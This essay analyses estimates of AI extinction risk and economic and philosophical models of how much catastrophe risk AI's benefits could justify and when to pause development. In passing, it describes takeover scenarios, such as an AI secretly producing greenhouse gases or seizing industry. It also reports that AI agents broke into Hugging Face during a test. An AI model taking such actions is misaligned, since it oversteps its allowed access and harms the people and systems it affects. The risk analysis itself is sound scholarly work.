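Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They wrote that a probability can come from past frequencies, from a theory or from someone's judgement. Human extinction has no past frequency, and nobody has a theory of AI as dependable as the physics that astronomers use to track asteroids. That leaves judgement, and experts' judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the risk of extinction at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' figure, and neither group changed its mind much after months of argument. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that such predictions are guesses influenced by people's wishes.

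The essay in Breakthrough Journal objects to the focus on extinction. It discusses a 2025 RAND study, which concluded that nuclear war could not kill everyone because there are too few warheads, but that AI might cause extinction by secretly producing powerful greenhouse gases. The essay challenges this distinction, because an AI that could secretly take over so much industry could presumably also make more warheads. It argues for examining disasters that could kill hundreds of millions of people, which would be terrible even if humanity survived.

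Harford adds that a forecaster can estimate a number accurately but choose the wrong thing to estimate. His example is a mainframe maker that forecast total demand for computing power but never considered that people might want laptops. A government could likewise know the risk of an AI catastrophe without knowing whether to prepare for a cyberattack or an engineered virus.

Defenders of estimates reply that every decision about a risk implies something about its probability, even if nobody names a number. Suppose a hospital group could pay $1 million a year for trained staff who would prevent a $1 billion loss if its AI failed. If the group declines, and cares only about money, it is acting as if the chance of failure is less than 1 in 1,000 a year. Its managers may never have considered that figure, and might be uncomfortable if they saw it.

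This reply is sound, but it supports less than its defenders sometimes suggest. The hospital group's decision implies only that the risk is below a certain level, which is no reason to trust a made-up figure. Knowing whether the risk is above or below 1 in 1,000 may be enough, and that is easier to judge than whether it is 2% or 10%. Officials can also look for measures that make sense across a wide range of probabilities.

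People who agree on the risk may still disagree about what to do. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 34% of researchers were most optimistic about faster AI development, and another 34% about slower development. In a newer survey, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

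### Could insurers do better?

American insurers already have to think about disasters that have never happened. Under a federal terrorism programme, they had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta, with the exact street corner, the amount of radioactive caesium and the direction of the wind. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose something similar for AI:

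1. An agency writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe, including who did what and where someone could have prevented it.
2. Underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do.
3. The underwriters also revise their estimates when real incidents occur.
4. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story, and starts again with a new one.

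The writers and the underwriters work independently, so that a writer's enthusiasm for a frightening story does not influence the estimate of its probability. In the simplest model, the expected loss per year is λ × E(Z), where λ is the expected number of events a year and E(Z) is the average loss from each. If underwriters expected the hospital group's $1 billion failure once in 500 years, the expected loss would be $2 million a year, twice the cost of the backup staff.

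Carpenter and colleagues mainly want to counter the assumption that the worst disaster so far is the worst possible. With each new story, somebody has at least considered an event that nobody had imagined before. The method may also calm exaggerated fears, because a vague threat can look much less likely once someone has to explain how every part of it would happen.

But insurers in the Atlanta exercise were mainly asked how much damage the bomb would do, which is easier to estimate than how likely it is. Underwriters have no past claims from AI takeovers, so their probabilities could be as arbitrary as anyone else's. A specific scenario can also mislead in either direction. Its details can make people overestimate its likelihood, but they can also underestimate the overall risk, because a bomb on that corner is far less likely than a bomb somewhere in the country. Carpenter and colleagues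 accept that their method cannot remove the deepest uncertainty.

### What range does the evidence permit?

The evidence does not rule out a risk this century well below 1%, or one of several tens of per cent. The expert panel's medians of 2% and 10% are reasonable figures to try in a calculation, but they summarise opinions about two imagined futures. The earlier calculation about catastrophe-free years showed that experience so far cannot narrow the range much. No one has shown enough to justify certainty that the danger is negligible or that disaster is nearly inevitable.

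Very little of this evidence concerns dependence. Irving was talking about superintelligence, and Hubinger about an AI that kills everyone. The AI Impacts question is broad enough to include a society that cannot manage without faulty AI, but respondents weren't asked to estimate that risk separately. A respondent who answered 10% might have been thinking only of machines that seize power.

The closest evidence comes from another Forecasting Research Institute question. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such events to come from cyberattacks and from AI errors in critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Those errors are much closer to the danger of dependence, but the threshold is low enough that a single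 train crash could meet it. The forecasts don't include probabilities for power outages that last months, or for hospitals no longer having enough staff to work without AI.

Insurers could estimate the risk from AI outages better than the risk from superintelligence, because computer systems fail regularly. If hospitals and banks recorded how long each AI failure lasted and how much work their staff managed by hand, insurers could use those records to estimate the cost of ordinary outages. They would still have to rely on judgement to estimate the cost of a failure that hit every hospital and bank at once.

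## How large a risk would the benefits justify?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity's choice about superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease. She may agree to an operation that could kill her today, because without it she would probably die within months. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die eventually unless medicine changes radically. Superintelligence might kill everyone at once, but it might also cure disease and stop ageing. Bostrom rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because it suggests that people would be safe if they refused to play.

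In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live. With it, everyone dies at once with probability x, and otherwise people have an average of L years left. Launching therefore lengthens the average life if

(1 − x) × L > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/L.

Bostrom puts L at 1,400 years. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and people who kept that risk forever would live about 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). With that value of L, any risk below 97% would be worth taking if only the average length of life mattered.

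The threshold falls quickly when AI achieves less:

| What AI achieves | Average years left | Highest worthwhile risk |
|---|---|---|
| It stops ageing | 1,400 | 97% |
| It doubles the human lifespan | 113 | 65% |
| It adds 20 years | 60 | 33% |
| It makes life 5% better but no longer | 40 | 4.8% |
| It adds one year | 41 | 2.4% |

Amodei thinks AI might double the human lifespan. That would add about 73 years, the current world life expectancy, to the 40 that the average person has left. Making life 5% better for those 40 years is worth as much as two extra years, so the threshold for that benefit is 1 − 40/42, or about 4.8%.

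### What would the benefits measured so far justify?

None of the medical studies described earlier has shown that AI makes patients live longer. Driverless cars come closest to a measured effect on survival. Americans drive 3 trillion miles a year. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that results in about 33,000 deaths a year, or roughly 1 in 10,000 people. If driverless cars prevented all of those deaths, the average American would live about eight weeks longer. By Bostrom's rule, that would justify a one-off risk of about 0.4% that everyone dies.

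This estimate is generous because it assumes perfect driverless cars on every road in the country. Benefits as large as those researchers have measured therefore justify only small risks of catastrophe. Even those risks would be hard to justify for frontier AI development, because a city can keep its driverless cars without anyone building superintelligence. The very high risk thresholds depend on radical life extension, which nobody has achieved in people.

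### Why the 97% is fragile

Bostrom's simplest model gives a year of life in 3000 the same weight as a year of life next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. One of the rates Bostrom uses in his more detailed models is 3% a year, at which a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as a year of life now.

Discounting future years at 3% a year lowers the highest worthwhile risk from 97% to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years lie too far ahead to count for much. If m is the yearly risk of death and ρ is the discount rate, the average remaining life is worth 1 ÷ (m + ρ) years. Without AI, m is 1/40, or 0.025, so that life is worth 1 ÷ 0.055, or about 18 years. With successful AI, m is 1/1,400, or about 0.0007, and the value rises to 1 ÷ 0.0307, or about 33 years. If life after superintelligence were also twice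 as good, the highest worthwhile risk would rise to 72%.

The model also assumes that superintelligence will stop ageing if it does not kill everyone. If the chance of this is only 1 in 10, and life otherwise goes on as before, the threshold without discounting is still 77%, because even a small chance of living 1,400 years greatly raises life expectancy. With the 3% discount rate, it is only 7%. A person could therefore accept Bostrom's reasoning, make these two fairly ordinary changes to his assumptions, and refuse a 10% risk of everyone being killed.

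Most people also value ten extra years more if they would otherwise have 30 than if they would otherwise have 1,390. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. A typical estimate from health economics is that the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin flip, because doubling her remaining years justifies at most a 40% risk of death. But she would accept a 93% risk for 1,400 years. The formula is based on lives of ordinary length, so it is probably a poor guide to lives that long.

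Finally, the rule assumes that medicine would make no great progress without superintelligence. If narrow AI tools or ordinary research could also stop ageing, superintelligence would add far fewer years and justify far less risk.

### Trading extinction risk for economic growth

AI might make people much richer even if it does not make them live longer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones works out how much extinction risk this would justify. He imagines a planner who can run a powerful AI for as long as she likes. While it runs, consumption per person grows by 10% a year, about five times the historical American rate, but each year brings a 1% chance of human extinction. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

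To compare money with lives, he uses the value of a statistical life. Suppose 100,000 people each pay $100 for a safety measure that will prevent one death among them. Together they have paid $10 million to save one life, without knowing whose, which is about the value US government agencies use. A 40-year-old has about 40 years left, so each year is worth about $250,000. That is roughly six times the $40,000 the average American consumes in a year.

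Running the AI for the first year costs a 1% chance of losing lives worth six years' consumption for every year that people would have lived. This is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. Since the AI raises consumption by 10%, the planner runs it. As people get richer, however, they will pay more to stay alive, while another 10% of consumption makes less difference to them. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the loss and the gain are then equal. In symbols, she runs the AI as long as

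δ × v < g,

where δ is the yearly risk of extinction, v is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, and g is the growth rate.

If the risk is 2% a year, the loss is 12% from the start, and the planner should never switch the AI on. So the decision can depend on whether the yearly risk is 1% or 2%, and nobody can measure the risk that precisely.

With a 1% risk, the result depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Economists describe this with a utility function, which gives a number for how good life is at each level of consumption. Jones uses several, with death always counting as zero. If c is consumption compared with today's, two of them are:

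- logarithmic utility, u = 6 + ln c, in which every doubling of consumption is equally valuable;
- utility with a risk aversion of 2, u = 7 − 1/c, in which each doubling is worth half as much as the one before.

Under logarithmic utility, v is also 6 + ln c. It reaches 10 when ln c = 4, or when people consume about 55 times as much as today. At 10% growth, this takes 40 years. The chance that humanity dies out during those years is 1 − e^(−0.01 × 40), or about 33%.

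With a risk aversion of 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c = 11/7, so people need to become only 57% richer. This takes about four and a half years and carries a 4% risk of extinction. With a risk aversion of 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years and accepts a risk of about 2%.

### Why the shape of the curve decides the result

The two formulas agree about life today and about the value of a small pay rise. They disagree about great wealth:

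| Consumption compared with today | Logarithmic utility | Risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Twice as much | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Ten times as much | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 55 times as much | 10.0 | 6.98 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 7.0 |

With a risk aversion of 2, the average American already has six-sevenths of the best life that money could buy, so she would be risking all of that for a chance at the last seventh. Under logarithmic utility, the potential gain has no upper limit, so a planner can justify almost any gamble if the prize is large enough. In the 40-year case, the planner accepts a 33% chance of extinction in exchange for a 67% chance of a life worth 10, which raises the average from 6 to 6.7.

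If AI could make people infinitely rich, logarithmic utility would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing. Another reason to doubt it is that most estimates of individuals' risk aversion are above 1, the value that corresponds to logarithmic utility, as Growiec and Prettner (2025) note in *The Economics of p(doom)*. But they caution that these estimates describe how individuals balance consumption now against consumption later, and that nobody knows whether the same number should apply to a gamble with humanity's survival.

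Extra consumption is worth more to poor people, so Jones expects people in the poorest countries to be more willing than rich people to gamble on much higher living standards.

### How much more would longer lives justify?

Jones's second model combines economic growth with better health. The planner faces a one-time risk of extinction when she adopts the AI, rather than a yearly risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes unlimited at once. AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy to 200 years.

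These are the highest risks of extinction that the planner would accept:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a risk aversion of 2, unlimited wealth justifies only about a 7% risk of catastrophe. People today are one-seventh short of the maximum well-being that wealth can provide. After discounting, ordinary growth will close half of that gap in the long run, so AI can add only the other half, or about 7%.

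Halving the death rate would justify a much larger risk. The model discounts the future by 1% a year, so a life is worth 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years, without AI and 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.005), or about 67 years, with it. By Bostrom's reasoning, that gain alone justifies a risk of 25%. Extra money matters less to people who are already rich, but they can enjoy extra years as much as anyone. Jones writes that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units".

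Bostrom and Jones seem to disagree about how much danger people should accept because they assume different benefits. Bostrom assumes people would gain centuries of life, while in Jones's first model they gain only money. When Jones includes longer lives too, he also finds that the highest risk worth accepting is large.

But halving the death rate is far beyond anything AI has done. It would reduce the yearly risk of death by 0.5 percentage points in Jones's model, while ending every road death in the United States would reduce it by about 0.01 points. If AI made people richer without greatly extending their lives, it would have to raise growth to 10% a year to justify a risk of even about 2–5%, assuming a risk aversion of 2 or 3.

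### Why do other economists accept so much less risk?

Growiec and Prettner examine an AI that takes over the main decisions in the economy. If it shares people's interests, consumption grows by perhaps 30% a year instead of 1.75%. If it does not, everyone dies at once. With a 3% discount rate and a risk aversion of 1.5, the value they regard as realistic, a planner would accept at most a 0.28% risk of everyone dying. Their text gives this limit as 0.0028%, but their table has the fraction 0.0028, which is 0.28%.

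With a risk aversion of 2, the limit is about 0.001%, or 1 in 87,000. Under logarithmic utility, it is 45%. This range is even wider than the one Jones found, and it comes largely from the value assigned to life in the model.

Growiec and Prettner set the utility of bare survival at zero, and their results correspond to a starting consumption of about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive. People that rich already have almost the maximum possible utility, so further growth can hardly help them. With a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with about six in Jones's model. At $40,000 a year, that would be more than $17 million for each year of life.

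Lowering the starting consumption until a year of life is worth six years of consumption raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%, or from 0.001% to about 8% with a risk aversion of 2. Jones's figure is better supported because it comes from values that agencies use for real safety decisions. The stricter limits of 0.28% and 0.001% are therefore weak evidence that people should refuse a risk of, say, 1%.

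Growiec and Prettner's warning still applies if AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more productive. In another version of their model, the yearly chance of extinction rises with consumption towards a maximum. With the same preferences and 30% growth, the planner accepts a maximum of only about 0.009% a year. The high value they place on life affects this result too, but it would be sensible to accept less risk here than if the risk were taken only once.

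### How much is it worth paying to reduce the risk?

Even someone who wants to develop AI quickly may find it worthwhile to spend heavily on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) multiplies the $10 million value of a life by a 1% risk of death. Avoiding that risk is therefore worth $100,000 per person, more than the $85,000 that the American economy produces per person each year. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people could spread the cost over that time by spending 5–10% of national income a year.

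That is the value of removing the whole risk, but safety spending might remove only part of it. Jones's main case assumes that the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1% and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's national income would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8% of its income on AI safety every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

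Jones compares this large sum with the nearly 4% of national income that Americans gave up in response to Covid-19, a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. He claims only that people have made large sacrifices to avoid a smaller risk of death, not that they gave up the right amount.

Jones's result depends on guesses about how well the spending would work and how large the original risk is. The best amount to spend would be zero if the spending were a fifth as effective, or if the original risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. Jones therefore ran 10 million calculations with different combinations of assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of national income. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the calculations and zero in a third.

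The same method can put a price on benefits. The average American user would want $98 a month to give up generative AI, according to Collis and Brynjolfsson's earlier estimate. That comes to about $47,000 over 40 years. At $10 million per life, this would compensate for a risk of death of just under 0.5%, which is close to the 0.4% for ending road deaths, though the two figures measure different things.

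The value of a statistical life is most reliable for small risks. Someone might pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. At the same rate, they would pay $1 million to avoid a 10% chance, but most people don't own that much.

### What if some people survive?

A catastrophe caused by dependence on AI might kill many people without killing everyone. Growiec and Prettner describe an economy run by an AI that stops working. By then people can no longer operate the machines that feed and supply them, so they have to rebuild with the skills they have left, perhaps amid violent conflict.

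Bostrom's rule can cover such cases, because he allows x to stand for the share of people expected to die. A 4% chance of a collapse that kills a tenth of humanity means an expected loss of 0.4% of people. By this measure, ending American road deaths would just about justify that risk. The comparison ignores injuries, hunger and years of hardship among the survivors, so the acceptable chance of a collapse should be lower than 4%.

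The expert panel's median estimates of the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 were 2% if progress is slow, which is below the 4% limit, and 10% if it is rapid, which is above it. People who expect only benefits of the size measured so far would therefore have little reason to welcome rapid progress, but those who expect AI to stop ageing could accept either risk.

However, Bostrom's simplest model can justify a choice that almost everyone would regard as mass murder. If superintelligence were certain to kill 97% of humanity and give everyone else 1,400 years of life, 240 million of 8 billion people would survive, with a total of 336 billion years ahead of them. Without superintelligence, the 8 billion would have 320 billion years between them. The average life would be longer with superintelligence, so building it is the better choice under this model.

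Killing 97% of people, chosen by lottery, would be plainly monstrous. Yet anyone who cares about the future of humanity should think it better than a gamble with a 97% chance of extinction, because it would leave survivors who could have children and rebuild. The gamble would be no fairer, since each person's odds of death are the same in both cases.

Bostrom replies that his simplest model shows when superintelligence would lengthen the average life, and was not meant to show which risks are acceptable. He also thinks people might have reasons to treat deliberate killing differently from allowing a technology to develop, even when the expected death tolls are equal. He adds that some people object to unequal outcomes, and the lottery would leave a few people living for centuries and most people dead.

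These are good reasons not to accuse him of favouring the lottery. But accepting them also means conceding the main point, that a longer average life is not enough to justify a choice. A government that cited the 97% threshold would still have to explain why fairness, the wrongness of killing and the survival of humanity did not count against its decision.

### Did the patient agree to the operation?

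In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom's paper for counting only people alive today and for considering little about them except how long and how well they live. Many people also want their descendants to flourish, or want humanity to continue. He suspects that an average person would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in order to live to 1,000.

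He offers no survey to support this guess, and people might change their minds after thinking about it. But if their answer still stayed low, a planner who launched superintelligence for their benefit would be overruling them. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, arguing that grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and younger people an earlier one for their parents' sake, so the effects may roughly cancel out. This argument covers only relatives and friends who already exist.

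The comparison with surgery is also weak on consent. A patient decides about her own body, and other people live on if she dies, but a company that launches superintelligence decides for billions of people who have not agreed. Häggström would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. Humanity as a whole, unlike the patient, does not have a fatal disease, although every individual will die without some medical breakthrough.

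He accuses Bostrom of encouraging people to rush ahead while leaving himself room to deny that he recommended it. The paper does say that its analysis implies no particular policy, and it lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire. In reply to similar criticism, Bostrom said that he does not endorse the paper's viewpoint as the whole truth. He thinks it is one of several moral views worth taking seriously, and that philosophers should work out what each implies. This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but readers who remember only the surgery comparison could easily miss that the paper explores just one of those views.

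### Do people who do not yet exist count?

Bostrom's paper takes a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who already exist. On this view, extinction would be terrible because it would kill about 8 billion people, but preventing future generations would add no further harm, because people who never exist are not deprived of anything. An impersonal view also counts people who might live in the future, even if their existence depends on the choice. Extinction would then be far worse, because it would also prevent all future lives.

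Neither view matches what people do. Governments spend much more on living citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now, which fits the person-affecting view better. But they also plan to keep nuclear waste safe for centuries, and few people would be indifferent to humanity ending after everyone now alive had lived a happy life.

The impersonal view can reverse Bostrom's conclusion. He describes his own 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, as showing that even very long delays in technology can be best in theory if they reduce the risk of extinction. This is because the future could be enormously long. If humanity could last for a billion years, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth 10 million years, far more than the 100 years lost to a century's delay.

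In a 2013 passage that Häggström quotes, he put the stakes even higher, writing that reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 times as much as a million lives. That implies at least 10 million billion (10¹⁶) future lives. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent all of the 62 million deaths that occur each year. On these numbers, delaying it by a year would still be worthwhile if the delay reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 160 million.

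A calculation that gives such weight to tiny probabilities is hard to trust. Nobody could tell whether a year's delay would reduce the risk by 1 in 160 million or increase it by the same amount, for example by giving a reckless developer time to catch up. The result would also depend almost entirely on a guess about how many people might live in the distant future.

Economists often avoid this problem by discounting the future, but that can lead to the opposite extreme. Growiec and Prettner's model includes a planner who decides whether to accept the risk from AI. With a 3% discount rate, 30% growth and a risk aversion of 1.5, she would accept the certain extinction of humanity if it came at least 196 years after AI took over, because everything after that counts for only about 0.3% of the total. With no discounting, she would refuse certain extinction at any date if humanity could otherwise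 continue forever.

Caring about future people does not always make a planner more cautious. Jones imagines a world in which the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles how long each of them lives. Every future generation would benefit, so a planner who values all of them equally would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. *Astronomical Waste* reaches a more cautious conclusion because it assumes people can wait and still have nearly all of the benefits later, whereas in Jones's example they must take the gamble now or never live longer. An impersonal view therefore gives strong reasons for patience if delay makes AI safer, but much weaker reasons to give up superintelligence for ever.

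Most people probably hold a position somewhere in between. Suppose someone values the continued existence of humanity as much as F extra years of life for everyone now alive, and thinks this value would be the same with or without superintelligence. Her threshold is then

x < 1 − (40 + F) ÷ (L + F).

Let F be the value a person places on humanity's future, measured in years of her own life. If F is 40, a life expectancy of 1,400 years still justifies a risk of up to 94%. The limit falls to 57% if F is 1,000 and to about 9% if F is 14,000. For benefits the size of ending American road deaths, even an F of 40 cuts the limit from about 0.4% to 0.2%. She can reject a large gamble for modest benefits without counting trillions of future people. To reject one for 1,400 years of life, she would have to value humanity's future very highly or doubt that superintelligence would deliver those years.

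## Is it better to wait, and for how long?

A patient who needs a dangerous operation may do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon, unless the disease is likely to kill her first. Bostrom applies this reasoning to superintelligence. The rule in the last section compared launching it now with never launching it, but people could also launch it later. Safety research could make a launch less dangerous every year, but in the meantime people would keep dying of diseases that superintelligence might have cured.

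Bostrom summarises an earlier model by Binder (2021), in which the best moment to launch comes when waiting no longer improves the odds faster than other dangers use up people's time. In a simple version, people should wait as long as

r × p ÷ (1 − p) > m.

Here p is the chance that a launch would kill everyone, and r is the yearly rate at which safety work lowers p. The hazard rate, m, is the chance that a living person will die in the next year.

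Suppose p, the chance that a launch is fatal, is 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. After one year it is about 45%, so the chance of surviving a launch has risen from 50% to about 55%, a relative increase of 10%. The average person has about 40 years left, so Bostrom sets m, the annual chance of dying from other causes, at 1/40, or 2.5%. Waiting the year is worthwhile because the 10% gain in the chance of surviving a launch exceeds the 2.5% chance of dying before it.

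The gain shrinks as a launch becomes safer. Once p has fallen to 20%, another year lowers it by only 2 percentage points. The chance of survival rises from 80% to 82%, an improvement of 2.5%, which is exactly what the year costs. People should therefore stop waiting when p reaches 20%, which takes about nine years (ln(0.5 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 9.2). For a group of 1,000 people, the results are:

| Wait | Risk at launch | People still alive at launch | Expected survivors of the launch |
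|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1,000 | 500 |
| 5 years | 30% | 882 | 615 |
| 9 years | 20% | 799 | 636 |
| 20 years | 7% | 607 | 565 |
| 39 years | 1% | 377 | 373 |

Someone who takes the impersonal view and cares mainly about whether humanity survives would wait much longer. Ordinary deaths do not end humanity, so for her m is only the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If we assume that risk is 0.1%, she should wait about 39 years, until p is about 1%. Humanity's overall chance of survival would then be about 95%, compared with 79% with a nine-year wait. But more than 60% of the people alive at the start would have died before the launch.

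These sums are illustrative, because nobody has measured the risk of a launch or how quickly it is falling.

### How quickly is AI becoming safer?

The best wait depends heavily on r. Bostrom calculated it for a launch that starts with a 50% risk:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

His figure of 9.4 years is slightly higher than the simple version's 9.2 because he also counts the years people live while they wait. The best wait is short if progress is very fast, because the danger soon falls, or very slow, because people would die waiting for little added safety.

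If safety work achieves nothing, people gain nothing by waiting, and the choice is again between launching now and never. The 97% limit from the last section applies, so in the model it is better to launch at once even with a 95% risk of killing everyone. Häggström singles out this result as an example of the paper's recklessness. Discounting distant years again lowers the limit sharply.

On the impersonal view, slow progress is a reason to wait longer. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, a planner facing a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year would wait about 170 years.

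Developers do not publish anything that could serve as r. They report how often a new model breaks rules in tests, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on some of these. But r has to measure the fall in the chance of catastrophe, and a new model can break fewer rules while being capable of much worse harm. If developers spend the waiting time making the system more powerful, the risk of launching it could rise.

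### What does a year of waiting cost?

Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% is too high for the first years of a wait. About 62 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.8%. The average person has 40 years left because most deaths come late, whereas a constant hazard rate assumes the same risk of death every year. With m at 0.8%, the best wait rises from 9 to 19 years. The true answer lies between those two figures, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they grow older.

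The cost of waiting also depends on what superintelligence would achieve. Bostrom assumes that it would end almost all deaths from disease and ageing. In general, his formula tells people to stop waiting when

p = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ is the rate with it. If superintelligence only halved the death rate from 2.5% to 1.25%, people should wait until p was 10%, or about 16 years. If it only ended road deaths, which kill about 1 in 10,000 Americans a year, they should wait about 64 years. A benefit the size of those that researchers have measured so far would therefore be almost no reason to hurry.

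A lower starting risk shortens the wait. If p is 10% and r is 10% a year, the first year of waiting improves the odds of survival by 1.1%. Bostrom's mortality figure of 2.5% is higher than that, so it implies an immediate launch. The actual death rate of 0.8% is lower and implies a wait of about three years. With a background extinction risk of 0.1%, the impersonal view implies 23 years. People who agree on p and r can therefore disagree by decades about when to launch AI.

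### Why Bostrom prefers a short, late pause

Safety research may go much faster once a powerful system exists, because researchers could study it directly instead of guessing from weaker systems, and could also use it to help with their work. Bostrom therefore thinks the best time to pause is after developers build the system and before they release it widely.

In one of his examples, researchers lower the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first three and a half months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. A risk of 50% falls to about 35% in the first few months and to 26% a year later. The best pause is 1.3 years, because by then the risk is falling by only 5% a year, and another year would improve the odds of survival by less than 2%, which is less than the 2.5% lost by waiting. The best pause is less than four months for a system that starts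 with a 5% risk and more than six years for one that starts with an 80% risk.

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the system were ten years away and safety work in the meantime lowered a 50% risk by only 5% a year, the best plan in his model would be to build it immediately, if developers could, and then pause for 1.3 years.

This conclusion relies on two doubtful assumptions. Bostrom chose the rates of progress himself, and he assumes that all the danger from the system comes at launch. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a powerful system can do harm while researchers are still studying it. A developer that hurries to build one will also have less time to improve the containment and interpretability tools that make studying it safe and useful.

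In another version of the model, people test the system to decide when to launch it. The system's chance of failing each test equals its risk of killing everyone, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times in five. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still help, but only if developers act on the results, launching sooner when a system keeps passing and holding back when it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk only from 15.4% to 16.9%.

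A badly run pause could be worse than none. Bostrom gives a long list of ways this might happen, including these:

- The pause comes too early, people decide that it was pointless, and they refuse to pause later when it would help.
- Research moves to secret projects or less careful countries.
- Governments exempt military AI, so work shifts from civilian uses to weapons.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, and AI then advances suddenly when the pause ends.
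- A temporary pause becomes permanent, and nobody ever gets the benefits.

Suppose a system launched today would carry a 20% risk. Suppose also that if people paused for three years instead, the sudden advance afterwards would raise the risk to 25%. Of 1,000 people, an average of 800 would survive an immediate launch. With m at 2.5%, an average of 928 would live until the later launch and 696 would survive it.

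Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these failures is, so his list is more a reason to design a pause carefully than to reject one. He also accepts that calls for a pause could do some good even if they fail, for example by bringing more money into safety research. Some of the dangers depend on who pauses. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on safety work, because that pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up.

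### What is it worth to learn before deciding?

Waiting can be valuable even if it doesn't make a technology safer. People may learn whether the technology is dangerous before they adopt it, while they can still refuse it. Economists call this benefit "option value."

Suppose a technology brings benefits worth 1 a year for 20 years but has a 10% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 100.

- Adopting it now is worth 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 10.
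- Waiting a year and learning the truth is worth 0.9 × 19 = 17.1, because people adopt the technology only if it is safe.
- Waiting a year and learning nothing is worth 19 − 0.1 × 100 = 9.

Waiting a year means losing that year's benefits, but knowing the truth prevents a much larger loss. People do not need to be confident that they will learn it. If q is the chance that they learn the truth during that year, waiting is better when 17.1q + 9(1 − q) is more than 10, which is true when q is above about 12%.

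The result changes if people can reverse the decision to adopt. Suppose they would notice at once if the technology was dangerous and could withdraw it after losing only 5. Adopting it now would then be worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 5 = 17.5, slightly more than waiting for the truth. A hospital that can easily return to its old appointment system therefore has little reason to wait before trying an AI one.

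### Do people learn more by waiting or by using AI?

Economists who accept all this can still reach opposite conclusions about AI, because they disagree on how people learn about its risks. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) modelled a society that learns about the risks of a new technology over time. They found that it should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, and that unregulated firms adopt it too fast because other people bear part of the harm.

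The published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* also finds that a more promising technology can deserve more caution, since faster growth is a reason for slower adoption if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. A model that can run a whole power grid is more useful than one that drafts letters, but it would also do far more damage if it were faulty.

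Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively prefer slower deployment. They suggest combining a tax on machine learning with limits on its use in particular sectors. A single rule for every sector would help but would usually be too strict for some uses and too lax for others.

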